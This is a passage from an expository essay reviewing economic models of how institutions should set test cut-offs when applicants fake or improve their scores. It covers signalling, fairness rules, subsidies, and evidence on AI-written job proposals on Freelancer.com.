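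However, a manager using this test would lose little by ignoring the correction in either case. Among 1,000 candidates, commitment prevents about half an error in the first row and 1.6 in the third, whereas faking causes about 16 and 27 errors respectively.

The choice matters more when the test separates the two types less well. If good candidates start with a readiness of only 1/3, the best cut-off to commit to jumps from about 0.21 to 0.79 as κ passes 1. Cut-offs near the middle provoke so much faking that the manager avoids them. Two groups with almost the same base rate could then face very different cut-offs.

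### When good candidates respond too

The advice reverses if only good candidates respond. Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun give the example of qualifying exams in graduate programmes, where able students can gain a lot by revising but weak ones may lack the background to benefit. Effort by good candidates is still wasteful in their model, because it makes nobody better, but the manager wants more of it because it helps tell the two types apart. When most candidates are good and the cut-off is low, raising it makes good candidates try harder, so the best commitment is a harsh one. When most are bad and the cut-off is high, the best commitment is a soft one, because lowering the cut-off gets good candidates who had given up to make an effort again.

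If both types respond, moving the cut-off changes how much effort candidates make, which in turn changes their chance of failing. The manager has to compare this change in good candidates' chance of failing with κ times the change in bad candidates' chance. Bad candidates' effort matters more if good ones are already so well prepared that more effort hardly helps them. Good candidates' effort matters more if faking is difficult enough for bad ones. Software that detects plagiarism may have moved journal editors towards the second case.

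The same test can produce either pattern. In one example, readiness runs from 0 to 1 and bad candidates start at 0. If good candidates start at 0.5, the best commitment is soft when κ is between 0.625 and 1, and harsh when κ is between 1 and 1.375. If good candidates start at 0.1, the best commitment is harsh when κ is between 0.89 and 1, and soft when κ is between 1 and 1.10. For some starting points in between, the best commitment switches between harsh and soft two or three times as κ rises, so the manager has no simple rule based on the base rate alone.

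When the cut-off affects both types' effort equally, a soft commitment may never be the best choice. Suppose effort peaks at the same cut-off for both types, as it does at 0.5 in the worked example. Below the peak, a higher cut-off makes everyone try harder, and the manager gains on balance because good candidates are in the majority. Above the peak, a higher cut-off makes everyone try less, which also helps the manager because bad candidates are then in the majority. The best commitment is therefore never below the after-the-fact best cut-off, whatever the base rate.

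### Why another model always favours a higher cut-off

Cunningham and Moreno de Barreda (2015), in *Equilibrium Persuasion*, also study noisy scores, but find that commitment always raises the cut-off. In their model, an admissions officer wants to accept applicants whose ability is above zero. Abilities are spread evenly between −T and T. Every applicant can raise their expected score above their ability. The effort this takes depends only on the number of points added, and each point takes more effort than the last. Luck then moves the actual score up or down, with small errors more likely than large ones.

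Applicants near the cut-off make the most effort, so expected scores bunch just above it and thin out just below it. An applicant who scores exactly at the cut-off is therefore more likely to have aimed above it and been unlucky than to have aimed below it and been lucky. This gives the officer reason to think well of the applicant and set a lower cut-off than the one that would fully offset faking. As a result, faking increases the number of people who get in, even though the officer knows about it.

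In a worked example, ability runs from −0.5 to 0.5 and luck changes the score by up to 0.25. Without faking, the cut-off is zero and half the applicants get in. With faking but no commitment, the cut-off rises to 1/12, half the rise needed to offset the faking, and 58.3% get in. With commitment, it rises to 1/6 and exactly half get in again. Bunching therefore keeps the cut-off below the level that would fully correct for faking, but still above the cut-off without faking. Under the model's assumptions, the increase in admissions can't exceed 10 percentage points if the cost of faking grows with the square of the points added.

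Applicants in this example each put in effort worth 1/12 of a prize on average, which equals their average gain from the extra places. Commitment removes those places but leaves the effort unchanged, so applicants are worse off.

The admissions officer wants to commit to a higher cut-off because raising it by one point shifts the whole pattern of responses up by one point. Each applicant then has the chance of acceptance that someone one point less able had before. The officer can only move this pattern, not reshape it, and does best by placing it so that as many people get in as would without faking. When scores are exact, the equivalent is adding the whole reach to the cut-off. But the commitment is harder to keep when scores are noisy. At the committed cut-off of 1/6, applicants who score just below the line have an average ability of about 1/12, so the officer would like to let them in.

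A later version of the paper has the title *Effective Signal-Jamming* (2019). According to Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun, it too finds that faking gets more people in and that commitment always leads to a harsh cut-off. The main differences between the two models are these:

| | Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun, when only bad candidates respond | Cunningham and Moreno de Barreda |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | Two types | Abilities spread evenly |
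| Who can fake | Bad candidates only | Everyone, at the same cost |
| Effect of a higher cut-off on total effort | Raises it, then lowers it | None |
| Best commitment | Below the after-the-fact best if most are good, above it if most are bad | Always above the after-the-fact best |

The assumption about who can fake seems to matter most. Having only two types of applicant isn't enough to make a soft commitment worthwhile, because its advantage disappears when both types respond equally. An institution deciding whether to go below the after-the-fact best cut-off should therefore ask whether its bad applicants respond much more than its good ones, and whether its cut-off is low enough that raising it would provoke the bad ones to fake.

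Neither model comes with a direct test. Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun point to new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration had marked as promising and later approved, although some of the drugs' trials showed little benefit. A lenient cut-off for promising drugs fits the researchers' result if it is mainly the makers of poor drugs who manipulate. But the agency could have had many other reasons for approving the drugs, and Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun leave the question to future research.

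Cunningham and Moreno de Barreda predict that if a university sets a separate cut-off for heavily coached applicants, it will still admit them at a higher rate than other applicants, and those it admits will be weaker on average. They note that Cambridge admitted 33.6% of privately educated applicants and 25.7% of those from state schools. At leading British universities, privately educated students were 5% less likely to get a first-class degree. These figures fit the prediction, but they would also fit an admissions process that failed to allow for coaching.

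### Testing only those who say they are good

A manager can get better results than any single cut-off gives by asking candidates whether they are good or bad. In the mechanism that Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun propose, candidates who say they are good take the test. Those who say they are bad skip it, and the manager accepts a fixed share of them at random. The manager sets this share so that bad candidates do as well by admitting they are bad as by faking, while good candidates prefer the test.

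In the first row of the worked example, the best cut-off for the test is about 0.280. A bad candidate who took the test would have a 24% chance of failing and would spend effort worth 2% of a prize. The manager can therefore reject 26% of the candidates who say they are bad without leaving them worse off than if they had taken the test. The extra 2 percentage points of rejection replace the effort they would have wasted on faking, and the manager benefits because she wants to reject bad candidates.

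| Errors among 1,000 candidates | κ = 0.615 | κ = 1.263 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody fakes, ordinary cut-off | 322.3 | 381.9 |
| Faking, no commitment | 338.3 | 409.3 |
| Faking, best committed cut-off | 337.8 | 407.7 |
| Test only those who say they are good | 330.6 | 396.1 |

The mechanism removes nearly half the errors that faking causes, far more than committing to a better cut-off does. It is also better for candidates in the second case, because the test's cut-off is 0.681 instead of 0.75, but in the first case they would prefer the committed cut-off of 0.25.

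The manager has to hire 74% of the people who say they are bad in the first case and 34% in the second, but once they have said so, the manager would rather reject them all. If candidates expect that, nobody will admit to being bad. A bank would also struggle to explain why it lent money to people who had said they wouldn't repay.

### Stricter tests without luck

Asking candidates for information can work even better when scores are exact. Qiu and Shan (2026), in *Testing under Strategic Manipulation*, start from the same problem as Cohen and colleagues, in which an agency must not pass anyone unqualified and candidates can prepare for its two tests one at a time. European banks have done something similar with their capital and liquidity rules. Because they reported on capital every quarter and on liquidity every month, some reduced their liquid assets just before the quarter ended and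 restored them afterwards. The European Central Bank responded by raising the capital requirement for six banks.

Qiu and Shan prove that the best tests, which are again stricter than the true criteria, come in a fixed order that candidates know. For every procedure with a random order, some procedure with a fixed order and suitable tests passes at least as many qualified candidates and still no unqualified ones. Keeping the order secret does make cheating harder, because a candidate who doesn't know which test comes first can't prepare for one and then switch to the other. The agency could therefore use less strict tests, but the secrecy also hurts qualified candidates.

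The agency can do even better if it lets candidates choose their procedure in advance. Qiu and Shan construct two procedures that both reject every unqualified candidate. Every qualified candidate can pass at least one of them, so the agency accepts all the qualified candidates and nobody else.

These results depend on candidates being unable to pass by luck. In Qiu and Shan's model, an unqualified candidate cannot pass a strict enough test, and so stops trying. In Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun's model, a bad candidate has some chance of passing at any cut-off below the top score, and raising a low cut-off slightly makes that candidate try harder.

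### Judging difficulty by the cut-off

All these models assume that applicants know how hard it is to pass. In practice, they may guess this from the cut-off. *Advising with Threshold Tests* (Izgarshev and Lukyanov, 2025) models an adviser who knows how difficult a project is and chooses the pass mark for a test of ability. The person taking the test knows neither their own ability nor the project's difficulty. After seeing the pass mark and whether they passed, they decide how much effort to put into the project, which succeeds if ability multiplied by effort equals or exceeds the difficulty.

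Izgarshev and Lukyanov prove that the best pass mark never falls as the project gets harder. Someone who understands this will take a high pass mark as a sign of a hard project, which reduces effort in the model. Passing has the opposite effect, because it suggests high ability and so makes effort more worthwhile. A high pass mark can therefore discourage even a person who has just passed, whereas someone who ignores the hint responds only to the result. An adviser might prefer to hide the difficulty by using the same pass mark for every project, but Izgarshev and Lukyanov find that this usually can't be sustained once people draw sensible conclusions from unexpected changes.

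The effort in this model is real work on a project after the test, not faking before it. But applicants could draw a similar conclusion when an institution raises its cut-off only to offset faking. Some good applicants may think the job or course has become harder and give up, even though they could still have passed.

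## Who can respond most cheaply?

A harsh cut-off is accurate only if good applicants make the effort to meet it, as 175 of them do at a cut-off of 70 in the example. The table compares results when everyone can respond, when only good applicants can, and when only the others can, all with a reach of 20 points.

| Cut-off | Errors if everyone responds | Errors if only bad applicants respond | Errors if only good applicants respond |
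|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 false positives, 0 false negatives | 200 false positives, 25 false negatives | 25 false positives, 0 false negatives |
| 60 | 100 false positives, 0 false negatives | 100 false positives, 100 false negatives | No errors |
| 70 | 25 false positives, 25 false negatives | 25 false positives, 200 false negatives | 0 false positives, 25 false negatives |

When only bad applicants respond, raising the cut-off from 50 to 70 keeps out 175 more bad applicants but also turns away 175 more good ones, so the institution gains nothing. The best cut-off is 60, but it still produces 200 errors, four times as many as the institution would make if nobody faked. When only good applicants respond, a cut-off of 60 produces no errors, which is better than the institution could do with honest scores.

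Most real cases lie between these extremes. Suppose good applicants have a reach of G points and bad ones a reach of B. At a cut-off of c, the last good applicants to get in start at c − G and the last bad ones at c − B. The best cut-off is where raising it by one more point would shut out equal numbers of each, which gives

best cut-off = 50 + (G + B)/2.

The number of errors at that cut-off is (20 − G + B)²/8 if the two reaches differ by at most 20 points.

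| Reach of good applicants | Reach of bad applicants | Best cut-off | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| 20 | 10 | 65 | 12.5 |
| 20 | 20 | 70 | 50 |
| 20 | 30 | 75 | 112.5 |
| 20 | 40 | 80 | 200 |

The average reach determines where the cut-off should be, but only the difference between good and bad applicants' reaches affects how many errors remain. If everyone could add ten more points, the institution could raise the cut-off by ten and be as accurate as before, but if only bad applicants could, no cut-off would fully restore that accuracy.

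### Spence's condition

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, explained how a demanding hurdle can reveal who is good even if clearing it makes nobody better. His example was education. Employers can learn something about workers from their education if able people find it easier to acquire. For a hurdle to work this way, each step towards it must be easier for good applicants than for bad ones.

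In the simplest case, everyone starts with the same score, so the institution can learn only from their effort. With v again the value of acceptance, let a point cost good applicants g and bad applicants b. Good applicants will clear a hurdle of h points if g × h is no more than v. Bad applicants will give up if b × h is more than v. The hurdles that only good applicants clear are therefore those where

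v/b < h ≤ v/g.

If each point costs good applicants a twentieth of the prize's value and bad ones a tenth, any cut-off above 10 points and up to 20 separates them perfectly. A cut-off of 20 sorts people no better than one of 11, but it costs each good applicant the full value of the prize instead of 55% of it. The economist David Autor concludes from Spence's paper that a market can produce too much information, because the information may be worth less than it costs to convey.

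The lowest hurdle that works is just above v/b, so each good applicant spends about g/b of the prize's value to clear it. That is half the value if points cost bad applicants twice as much as good ones, and nine tenths if they cost bad applicants only a ninth more. If points cost both groups the same, no hurdle works.

In the running example, honest scores already separate most good applicants from bad ones, so the institution can do reasonably well even when raising a score is equally hard for both groups. It can avoid all errors only if good applicants' reach is at least 20 points longer than bad applicants'.

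### When cost depends on the group

The cost of raising a score by a point may depend on something other than whether the applicant is good. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) gives the example of the SAT, an American university entrance test. Preparation courses teach tricks for raising the mark, and richer families can more easily afford them. A good applicant from a poor family may then be able to raise their score by less than a bad applicant from a rich family.

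Hu and colleagues model two groups of applicants, one of which is disadvantaged because its members find each extra point harder to gain. They assume that honest scores perfectly separate qualified from unqualified applicants within each group, and that the honest score needed to qualify is no higher in the disadvantaged group. The institution could judge either group perfectly on its own by taking the cut-off it would use for honest scores and adding the most that group's members would raise their scores to get in. Members of the advantaged group would raise their scores further, so that group needs a higher cut-off, and a single cut-off usually can't judge both groups perfectly.

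The best single cut-off lies between the two perfect ones, however the institution weighs false positives against false negatives. Below that range, the institution could raise the cut-off and exclude more bad applicants without losing any good ones. Above it, the institution could lower the cut-off and admit more good applicants without letting in any bad ones. Within the range, every false positive is in the low-cost group and every false negative is in the high-cost group.

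The weights and the way costs rise both affect which group's applicants the institution misjudges more often. Hu and colleagues work out a case with equal groups, evenly spread scores, equally bad errors, and costs in one group that are a fixed multiple of those in the other. If each extra point costs more as the score rises, the institution should choose the top of the range, where it errs only by rejecting good applicants in the high-cost group. If each extra point costs less, it should choose the bottom, where it errs only by accepting bad applicants in the low-cost group.

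The running example shows the same pattern, but less clearly because its honest scores are imperfect. Suppose we split the 1,000 applicants into two equal groups with the same scores and share of good applicants. The low-cost group has a reach of 20, and the high-cost group has a reach of 10.

| Cut-off | Low-cost group: false positives | Low-cost group: false negatives | High-cost group: false positives | High-cost group: false negatives | Total errors |
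|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 for everyone | 50 | 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 75 |
| 65 for everyone | 28.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 28.1 | 62.5 |
| 70 for everyone | 12.5 | 12.5 | 0 | 50 | 75 |
| 70 for low-cost, 60 for high-cost | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 50 |

At the best single cut-off, 65, a good applicant in the high-cost group is nine times as likely to be rejected as one in the low-cost group. These rejections are in addition to the widening gap in burden that Milli and colleagues describe.

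### Separate cut-offs

Separate cut-offs remove the 12.5 extra errors and give both groups the same error rates, but they don't equalise effort. With cut-offs of 70 and 60, good applicants in the low-cost group put in effort worth about 40 prizes in total, compared with about 17 in the high-cost group, where fewer people need to raise their scores. The institution also has to know how far each group can raise its scores, and people within a group may differ as much as the groups do. A rich applicant in a mostly poor group would get the lower cut-off despite being able to raise their score as far as someone in the low-cost group.

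The law often forbids separate cut-offs for different groups. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from using different cut-offs on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It makes no exception for groups that find it harder to raise their scores. In *The Civil Rights Act of 1991*, an article for an FBI bulletin, Sauls describes a police force that requires male recruits to run two miles in under 18.5 minutes and female recruits in under 20. Research suggested these times showed equal fitness, but they are still different cut-offs for men and women.

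A single cut-off can also be unlawful. A U.S. District Court accepted that a test used by the Delaware State Police was valid and reliable, but ruled that the force had not shown that its cut-offs measured the minimum qualifications needed for the job. An employer that raised its cut-off from 50 to 70 to offset faking might find this difficult to show, since an honest score of 50 would be enough for the job. If a group can raise its scores by only 10 points, the employer could not argue that everyone with an honest 50 can reach 70.

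### Subsidies

An institution that can't set separate cut-offs might instead help the high-cost group raise its scores. In the example, suppose it pays half of that group's costs, so that everyone has a reach of 20. The best single cut-off then rises from 65 to 70, and errors fall from 62.5 to 50.

The high-cost group as a whole gains nothing from the subsidy. Its members who start with scores between 50 and 60 benefit, but those who start between 60 and 70 lose just as much in total because they have to reach a higher cut-off. The low-cost group loses the equivalent of 25 prizes. The institution spends the equivalent of 50 prizes to prevent 12.5 errors, so the subsidy is worthwhile for it only if preventing an error is worth more than four prizes to it.

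Hu and colleagues prove that a subsidy can be even worse, harming some people in both groups and helping only the institution. In their example, scores run from 0 to 1, and the institution does best by paying about 44% of the high-cost group's costs and raising the cut-off from 0.40 to 0.55. Before the subsidy, it judged everyone in that group correctly. Afterwards, it rejects good members who start between 0.30 and 0.35, and those who still have to raise their scores pay more than before, despite the subsidy. In the low-cost group, bad applicants who start between 0.27 and 0.40 are no longer accepted, and the rest have to raise their scores by more. In another example, both groups and the institution would all be better off if nobody could change a score.

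These harms arise because the institution raises the cut-off in response, so it could prevent them by promising not to. The result also depends on what the subsidy pays for. *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) studies subsidies that make real improvement cheaper but leave the cost of faking unchanged. In its model, a larger subsidy never raises either group's costs, and the gap between the groups disappears as the subsidy grows.

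### When AI writes the application

AI writing tools make it easier for nearly everyone to write an application. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied the tools' effect on Freelancer.com, where freelancers apply for short jobs with a price and a written proposal. The sample covers about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. They used a language model to score how well each proposal fitted the job, from 0 to 18, and measured effort as the time between opening the job post and applying.

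Before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, tailored proposals worked much as Spence's theory predicts. The same freelancer wrote a more tailored proposal when they spent longer on it, and freelancers who had spent longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved the freelancer's chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, when typical bids were around $150.

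By 2024, the same difference was worth only $15, and tailoring no longer predicted a five-star result. Proposals written with the platform's AI tool scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT. Among the AI-written proposals, those that took longer scored lower. Time spent still predicted good work, but employers couldn't see it and could no longer infer it from the text.

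These results were observed, but the study's best-known figures come from a simulation. Galdin and Silbert modeled the market as it was before ChatGPT, then removed all the information in the proposals. Employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, partly because more able freelancers tended to have higher costs and struggled to compete on price alone. The real change was probably smaller, since employers in 2024 still gave some weight to tailoring.

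*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025; revised November 2026) provides better evidence of cause and effect. It uses the April 2023 launch of the platform's AI tool, which only freelancers on certain membership plans could use, and covers 5.8 million applications over eight months. Using the tool made a cover letter about 1.3 standard deviations more tailored. Access to it helped weaker writers most. Freelancers whose earlier letters had been one standard deviation more tailored than average gained about half as much as the average freelancer.

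After the launch, the link between tailoring a letter and being contacted by an employer fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, because employers couldn't tell which letters had been written with it. Freelancers who still wrote their own letters therefore benefited less from doing so. Cui and colleagues found no change in wages or in the overall numbers of hires and completed jobs. These figures could stay the same even if weaker freelancers replaced stronger ones, so they don't show whether the simulation is right.

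When an AI system reads the applications, the choice of writing tool may matter too. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports this preference even when the candidates are equally good. How far applicants can raise their scores would then depend partly on which tool they happened to use.

### Why a higher bar doesn't restore the signal

Employers might respond to better letters by demanding even better ones. This works if the tool leaves good applicants with a large enough cost advantage. Suppose it cuts the cost of a point from a twentieth of a prize to a fortieth for good applicants, and from a tenth to a thirtieth for bad ones. If everyone starts with the same score, the hurdles that separate the two groups move from between 10 and 20 points to between 30 and 40. But clearing the lowest of these hurdles now costs each good applicant three quarters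 of a prize instead of half, because they need three times as many points at half the cost each.

Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, finds the same effect in a model where AI saves weaker applicants more effort than it saves stronger ones. Even if employers still identify everyone correctly, the extra output strong applicants have to produce can take more effort than AI saves them. Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026), in *AI and the Market for Signals*, study workers who can buy AI output and submit it as their own. Unless that output is very cheap, the most able workers end up working harder than before AI, to stay ahead of those who buy it.

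If the tool cuts the cost of each point to a hundredth of the prize for everyone, both types will clear any cut-off up to 100 points and neither will clear a higher one. Raising the cut-off can then stop everyone from trying, but it can't separate the two types. In Vaccari's model, the signal can fail even while the types' costs still differ. A slightly better letter doesn't show that an applicant is strong, because a weak applicant with AI can produce it at lower cost than a strong one without it. A much better letter would be convincing, but it may cost more than being recognized as strong is worth, in which case everyone sends the same letter.

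A score that also reflects honest differences is more robust, because the institution can raise the cut-off as everyone's reach grows, up to the top of the scale. If the reach in the running example rose to 60, the cut-off would have to be 110, but the scale stops at 100. At best, the institution could set the cut-off at 100, which would let in 100 bad applicants. Cover letters have a similar limit, since a letter can't be more than fully tailored to the job. Before ChatGPT, proposals on Freelancer.com stood out to employers if they scored above about 12, and more than half of AI-written proposals now score above that.

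Employers can look instead for evidence that AI gives less help in producing. Vaccari's example is a supervised work trial, which separates strong applicants from weak ones if it is easier for the strong and long enough to deter the weak. Employers on Freelancer.com turned to the platform's reputation score, and Cui and colleagues found that the link between a freelancer's score and being contacted rose by 22%. But Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and other visible characteristics explain only about 3% of the differences in ability that proposals used to reveal, and a good freelancer who has just joined has no reputation yet.

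## Does responding make applicants better?

When applicants raise their scores by studying, saving or training, at least some of the gain may reflect real improvement. An institution that treats the whole gain as fake may then set its cut-off too high.

Suppose all the added points in the running example reflect real improvement, so that someone who rises from 45 to 60 becomes as likely to be good as someone who scored 60 from the start. The same 200 people respond at each cut-off as before, and the total errors are as follows.

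- **Cut-off of 50:** Everyone who starts between 30 and 50 reaches 50, where half of applicants are good. This makes 200 × 50% = 100 false positives. Of the 100 people who start between 50 and 60, 25% are bad, which adds 25 more, for a total of 125. Everyone rejected started below 30 and is bad, so there are no false negatives.
- **Cut-off of 60:** Everyone who starts between 40 and 60 reaches 60, where all applicants are good, so there are 200 × 0% = 0 false positives. Everyone rejected started below 40 and is bad, so there are no false negatives either.
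- **Cut-off of 70:** Everyone accepted is good, so there are no false positives. The 100 people who start between 40 and 50 can't reach 70 and don't try. Since 25% of them are good anyway, there are 100 × 25% = 25 false negatives.

| Cut-off | False positives | False negatives | Total errors if everyone fakes instead | Bad applicants who become good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 125 | 0 | 200 | 75 |
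| 60 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 70 | 0 | 25 | 50 | 25 |

With a cut-off of 60, the institution makes no errors, so this cut-off is best however the institution weighs the two kinds of error. More bad applicants also become good ones at 60 than at any other cut-off.

Setting the cut-off slightly too high does less harm than setting it slightly too low. A cut-off of 65 produces about 6 errors, while 55 produces about 56, because everyone who responds to the lower cut-off stops at 55, where a quarter of applicants are still bad.

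Most groups of applicants probably contain both fakers and improvers. If a share f of those who respond fake and the rest improve, regardless of where they start, the best cut-off is

60 + 20f/(1 + f).

This gives 64 if a quarter fake and about 67 if half do, so even a minority of fakers justifies a cut-off several points above 60.

### Between the ordinary and the harsh cut-off

Shrivastava and colleagues argue that when responding makes applicants better, the best cut-off generally lies between the ordinary one and the harsh one. Their result applies when there is a single score, both kinds of error are equally bad, and each extra point takes the same effort to gain.

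The lower bound holds because raising a cut-off that is below the ordinary one reduces errors in two ways. Applicants who still respond have to improve further, so they become more likely to be good. Those who give up would have been more likely bad than good even after improving, so rejecting them also reduces errors. The institution should therefore keep raising the cut-off at least until it reaches the ordinary one.

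The people who give up when the cut-off rises above the harsh one had starting scores above the ordinary cut-off. They were probably good from the start, so rejecting them adds errors. This argument for the upper bound leaves out the extra improvement by people who still respond, but that improvement is usually small because most people with such high scores are already good.

The upper bound can fail when quality rises sharply just above the harsh cut-off, because one inequality in the proof is in the wrong direction. Suppose nobody below 50 is good, 60% of people between 50 and 72 are good, and everyone from 72 upwards is good. The ordinary cut-off is still 50 and the harsh one is still 70. With a cut-off of 70, the institution accepts 88 bad applicants. With a cut-off of 72, everyone who responds becomes good, and the institution's only errors are rejecting 12 good applicants. The bound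 holds in the running example, where everyone above 60 is good.

The paper advises choosing the harsh cut-off over the ordinary one when unsure, and that advice doesn't depend on this bound. Applicants who start between 30 and 50 would rise to 50 under the ordinary cut-off, and accepting them would be wrong half the time. The harsh cut-off rejects them, which is wrong less than half the time. Applicants who start above 50 get in either way, and the harsh cut-off makes some of them better. In the example, the harsh cut-off makes 25 errors and the ordinary one makes 125.

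All of this assumes that a score an applicant has raised predicts quality as well as an original score. That is reasonable for a student who learns the whole syllabus, but less so for one who learns only the topics likely to be on the exam. The assumption also implies that borrowers who open new credit cards to lower their debt relative to their limits become more likely to repay.

Shrivastava and colleagues tested their approach on four real data sets and an artificial one. They compared a standard rule that doesn't account for responses, one designed for people who fake and one designed for people who improve. The table shows each rule's percentage of wrong decisions after people had responded by improving.

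| Data | Ignores responses | Expects faking | Expects improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 62.4 | 15.5 | 15.8 |
| Home-equity credit | 38.9 | 32.5 | 22.0 |
| Law students | 5.3 | 30.1 | 4.7 |
| ACS (income) | 40.6 | 19.5 | 6.4 |
| Artificial | 36.6 | 21.1 | 6.3 |

In the ACS data, the standard rule led 4,091 people to respond, of whom 1,330 went from bad to good. The rule designed for applicants who improve led only 2,640 to respond, but 2,310 of them became good. In the law student data, the rule designed for applicants who fake did worse than the standard one. This is consistent with the theorem, which compares the best possible rules, while these were trained on limited data and adjusted for very unequal numbers of good and bad cases.

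The experiments can't test the main assumption, because nobody in the data responded to these rules. The researchers estimated how quality depended on the original characteristics and used that relationship to generate the new outcomes.

### When applicants choose how to respond

In Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's model, applicants can either fake or improve. Faking takes less effort, but improving tends to add more points and always turns a bad applicant into a good one. Applicants don't know exactly how many points either will add. Their choice depends on how far below the cut-off they start and how much effort improving would take.

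| Cost of improvement | What applicants do, from the lowest scores up to the cut-off |
|---|---|
| Low | Nothing, then improve, then fake |
| Moderate | Nothing, then fake, then improve, then fake |
| High | Nothing, then fake |

People just below the cut-off always fake, because they need few points and faking, which costs less than improving, will probably provide them. In the paper's simulation, faking costs 20% of the prize and improving costs 30%. At those costs, a bad applicant fakes if they are within about 12 points of the cut-off on a 100-point scale, improves if they are 12 to 71 points below it, and does nothing if they are further below.

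These ranges move up with the cut-off. An applicant 10 points below the cut-off would fake, but if the firm raised it by 10 points, the same applicant would be 20 points below and would improve instead. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh prove that, under certain conditions on scores and on how well each method works, a firm that anticipates responses sets a higher cut-off than one that doesn't. Fewer bad applicants then get in by faking, but more good ones do, so the higher cut-off places a burden on good applicants. If improvement isn't too demanding, more applicants of both types get in by improving. If it is too demanding, nobody improves, and raising the cut-off only changes who fakes.

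The simulation uses American credit scores for Black and white borrowers, with 1,000 applicants in each run and base rates from 10% to 90%. More bad applicants improved when the lender anticipated their responses, especially when the base rate was low. But where most applicants were bad, that lender chose a lower cut-off than one that didn't anticipate responses. This may be because everyone who improves in this model becomes good, whatever their final score. A low score reached through improvement is then better evidence that an applicant is good than the same score without improvement, so the lower bound of Shrivastava and colleagues may not apply.

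The simulation may also overstate how much applicants can raise their scores by responding. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh cite evidence that real improvement adds 45 to 85 points to a credit score, and faking adds 7 to 45. Credit scores run from 300 to 850, so real improvement adds about 8% to 15% of the range. In the simulation, improvement raises bad applicants' scores by 45% to 85% of the range.

### How fairness rules can weaken the incentive

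Alhanouti and Naghizadeh also consider two fairness rules, one requiring equal acceptance rates across groups and the other requiring this only among good applicants. A firm typically complies by lowering the cut-off for the disadvantaged group and raising it for the other. Under the paper's conditions, members of the disadvantaged group then improve less, and more of its bad applicants get in by faking. The opposite happens in the advantaged group. These effects can occur even if improving is equally hard for both groups and they differ only in their past scores and base rates.

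In the simulation, a lender that ignored responses had to lower the cut-off for Black borrowers a lot to equalise acceptance rates, and fewer of them became good than when the rates did not have to be equal. A lender that anticipated responses needed to lower it much less, because it expected some borrowers to improve enough to reach the cut-off. More borrowers in both groups became good under this lender.

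Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, had already found that a lower standard could reduce the incentive to gain skills. In their model, workers decide whether to invest in becoming qualified for a better job. Employers then see each worker's group and a noisy test score, but not whether the worker is qualified. If employers expect few members of a group to be qualified, they require a higher score from it. Gaining the skills may then improve a worker's chances so little that few do it, and the employers' expectation turns out to be correct. This can happen even if the groups are initially identical.

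For example, suppose test scores run from 0 to 1. An unqualified worker passes a cut-off of s with probability 1 − s, and a qualified one with probability 1 − s². Becoming qualified therefore raises the chance of passing by s(1 − s), which is small when the cut-off is very low or very high. Suppose also that in each group, 36% of workers can become qualified for up to 9% of the value of the job, 39% for up to 11% and 71% for up to 16%. If hiring an unqualified worker is as bad as rejecting a qualified one, employers can end up treating the groups as in the first two rows below.

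| | Cut-off | Unqualified workers who pass | Qualified workers who pass | Workers who become qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured group | 0.20 | 80% | 96% | 71% |
| Other group | 0.90 | 10% | 19% | 36% |
| Other group, after a rule requiring equal promotion rates | 0.13 | 87% | 98% | 39% |

The last row assumes that the other group is small, so employers meet the rule by changing only that group's cut-off. Its members had little reason to gain skills before the rule because they would probably fail anyway, and they still have little reason because they will now probably pass anyway. Employers still believe, correctly, that fewer of the group's members are qualified.

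Coate and Loury also find conditions under which the rule avoids this outcome and always eliminates the false expectations, and they suggest that rewarding workers directly for advancing would be more reliable. *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action* (Carlin, Kidd and Pot, 2007) tested the model in a laboratory and easily reproduced the good outcome. Where the theory predicted the bad one, people invested more than expected.

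### Standards that motivate some and discourage others

In *A Simple Model of Educational Standards*, Costrell (1994) asks how hard a school-leaving diploma should be to get. Employers in the model see only whether a student has the diploma, so nobody does more work than it requires. Raising the standard makes students who still meet it work harder, but some others give up and do no work.

Let F(y) be the share of students who would give up at a standard of y, f(y) the share who would give up for each further point, and y₀ the productivity of someone who does no work. Total productivity is highest when

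1 − F(y) = f(y) × (y − y₀).

The left side is the gain from raising the standard by one point, since everyone who still passes becomes one point more productive. The right side is the loss from those who give up. If the highest standards that students would meet are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and y₀ is zero, average productivity is highest at a standard of 50. Half the students then pass, and the average is 25, compared with 24 at a standard of 40 or 60. A policymaker who gives more weight to the least productive would choose a lower standard, such as 33, which two thirds of students would meet.

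Costrell finds that the standard shouldn't always be lower when students are less willing to work. If fewer students are then close to giving up, raising the standard may do less harm. He also finds that giving employers full information about achievement would raise average achievement if students differed enough from one another. But if students were nearly identical, a pass mark could make them work harder.

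Parents may respond to the standard too. *Educational Standards and Parental Investment* (Dasgupta and Sethi, 2025) shows that a standard can make some students work harder but lead their parents to invest less in preparing them, because the child's own effort to pass partly makes up for the lower investment.

### What happened when a pass mark rose

The GED is an American test that lets people who leave high school early earn an equivalent certificate. In January 1997, its organisers required every state to set a minimum score of 40 on each of the five parts and an average of 45. Nineteen states already did so, 26 had to raise their minimum from 35, and five had required only one of the two conditions. *Taking the Easy Way Out* (Heckman, Humphries and colleagues, 2008) compared changes in states that had to raise their standards with changes in states that didn't.

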